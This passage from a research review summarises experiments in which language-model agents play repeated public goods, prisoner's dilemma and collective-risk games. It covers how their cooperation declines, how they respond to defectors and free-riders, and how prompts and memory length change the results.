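Two other studies show how cooperation changes over time when every player is a model. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran ten-round public goods games in groups of three, using the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Each player could contribute 10 units, and the return factor was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. If one player defected, each of the two contributors would lose 2.7 units at the lowest return factor, but would still gain 3.3 at the middle one and 9.3 at the highest.

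Cooperation was higher when the return factor was higher, but it fell over the ten rounds, as it does among people. It started at about 40 to 60 per cent, and by the end the three players in a group usually made the same choice, mostly to defect. The decline was steeper with instructions in Vietnamese than in English. Models told to be selfish contributed 2 per cent of the time or less. When models were told to be cooperative, some were still contributing late in the game while others defected, so the instruction raised their tolerance in practice. Each condition had no more than ten runs, so small differences between models mean little.

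Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1,229-person network experiment described earlier with language models in place of people (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*). They tested nine open models on a lattice of 625 players, each with four neighbours, and found that cooperation varied widely between them. A version of Meta's Llama 4 matched people most closely, and they then studied it in detail. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, but the average was somewhat lower (29 per cent on the lattice, compared with 37 per cent for people).

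The model did not respond to defecting neighbours as people had. After it had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average, depending on how many neighbours had cooperated. After it had defected, it responded to its neighbours in the opposite direction to people. The model's players were also much more alike than people were. Groups with similar averages can therefore differ in how much defection they tolerate, and a group of models might react differently from a group of people if the number of defectors changed.

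Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced 20 per cent of the players with ones that chose at random. Cooperation still fell quickly and then stabilised. The model's response after cooperating came closer to people's, but a 25-point gap remained. The random players cooperated half the time, more often than the model's players, so this did not test resistance to defectors.

### One missed payment in the collective-risk dilemma

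In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models under the rules of Milinski's experiment, in which six players have ten rounds to collect 120 units, or 20 each. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

In one test, a single model played with five programs that never contributed. No model can reach the target alone, so the best response is to give nothing. A player who doesn't know that its partners are programs might still reasonably contribute at first, in case they change. After six or seven rounds, though, the target is out of reach even if everyone gives the maximum from then on. The table separates contributions before and after that point:

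| Model | Units given while success was still possible | Units given after it became impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Gemini kept contributing roughly its usual share until success was impossible, then stopped. Claude and GPT stopped sooner. Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts when nothing could be gained, which no belief about the other players can justify.

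When different models shared a group, a much smaller defection could make the group fail. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target because nearly every one gave exactly 2 units in every round. Qwen usually did the same for nine rounds and gave nothing in the last. Groups of one Qwen player and five Gemini players reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A single missed contribution in the last round leaves the fund at 118 units, short of the target, and the other players have no later round in which to make up the difference.

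Groups of Claude or Grok players could still succeed after the same missed payment because they had given more than they needed to. Six Claude players gave about 125 units in total, which cost them little. Over all levels of risk, Claude players kept 18.9 units on average and Gemini players kept 20, while Grok players gave far too much and kept only 5. Huynh and colleagues estimate that if Qwen had paid 2 units in the last round instead of nothing, 92 per cent of the 323 failed mixed games with Qwen would have succeeded, assuming the other players acted the same.

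Contributing extra also attracted free-riders. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when its five partners were copies of Grok, and Claude and Gemini also gave less than an equal share. Contributors face the same trade-off when they choose a tolerance, except that here their safety margin comes from larger contributions.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if players copied higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen did best because it contributed less than its partners. At a 90 per cent risk, groups selected in this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen evenly. In a population of 30, which formed groups of six at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Willis and colleagues simulated larger groups, whereas here the population grew and the group size stayed the same.

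### Prompts, model size and anonymity

The wording of the instructions strongly affects how much models cooperate. In the collective-risk experiment, the original prompt did not give players a goal. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss, although this only cost them money. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude cut its contribution at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini from 20.0 to 1.4. At a 90 per cent risk, both still gave an equal share. Some of the models' apparent tolerance may therefore be a habit of paying a fair share unless told otherwise.

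Willis and colleagues found that even synonyms produced different strategies. With all three models, the word "collective" produced strategies for the shared-resource game that were closer to the selfish ones than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

Most of these experiments used small or inexpensive models, and Willis and colleagues also asked theirs for little reasoning to save money. Stronger models might write better strategies, but wouldn't necessarily cooperate more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, cite earlier studies in which reasoning models cooperated less than others. In their own games, cooperation fell as models saw more of the past, and asking the models to reason step by step often made the drop larger.

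Players in the study by Willis and colleagues were anonymous, so they couldn't single out defectors. Willis and colleagues suggest that large groups of assistants will need reputations, communication or limits on what they can do, but did not test any of these.

### Longer games and longer memories

Most of these games lasted between 10 and 30 rounds, and the players usually knew which round would be the last. Nearly all the selfish strategies in the fingerprint tests defected in the final round. Short games also leave little time for the effects of a defection to build up.

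Liu and colleagues ran games of up to 500 rounds between two or three copies of the same model, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the players saw more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but only 21 per cent when it saw 80. In the public goods game, the cooperation rate of one version of Llama 4 fell from 83 to 46 per cent.

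One defection can lead to retaliation, and players with a long memory see both for many rounds, which makes them less willing to cooperate again. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation recovered substantially, so the decline came from the record's content and not simply its length. In the other ten combinations, players cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time however much of the history they could see, and their written reasoning referred more often to future rounds.

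To test whether such reasoning helps, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had fallen in all four games, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including the three it had not been trained on. But nearly all of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may also have learned simply to cooperate more. The experiment didn't include a permanent defector, against whom a model that had learned only to cooperate would do badly.
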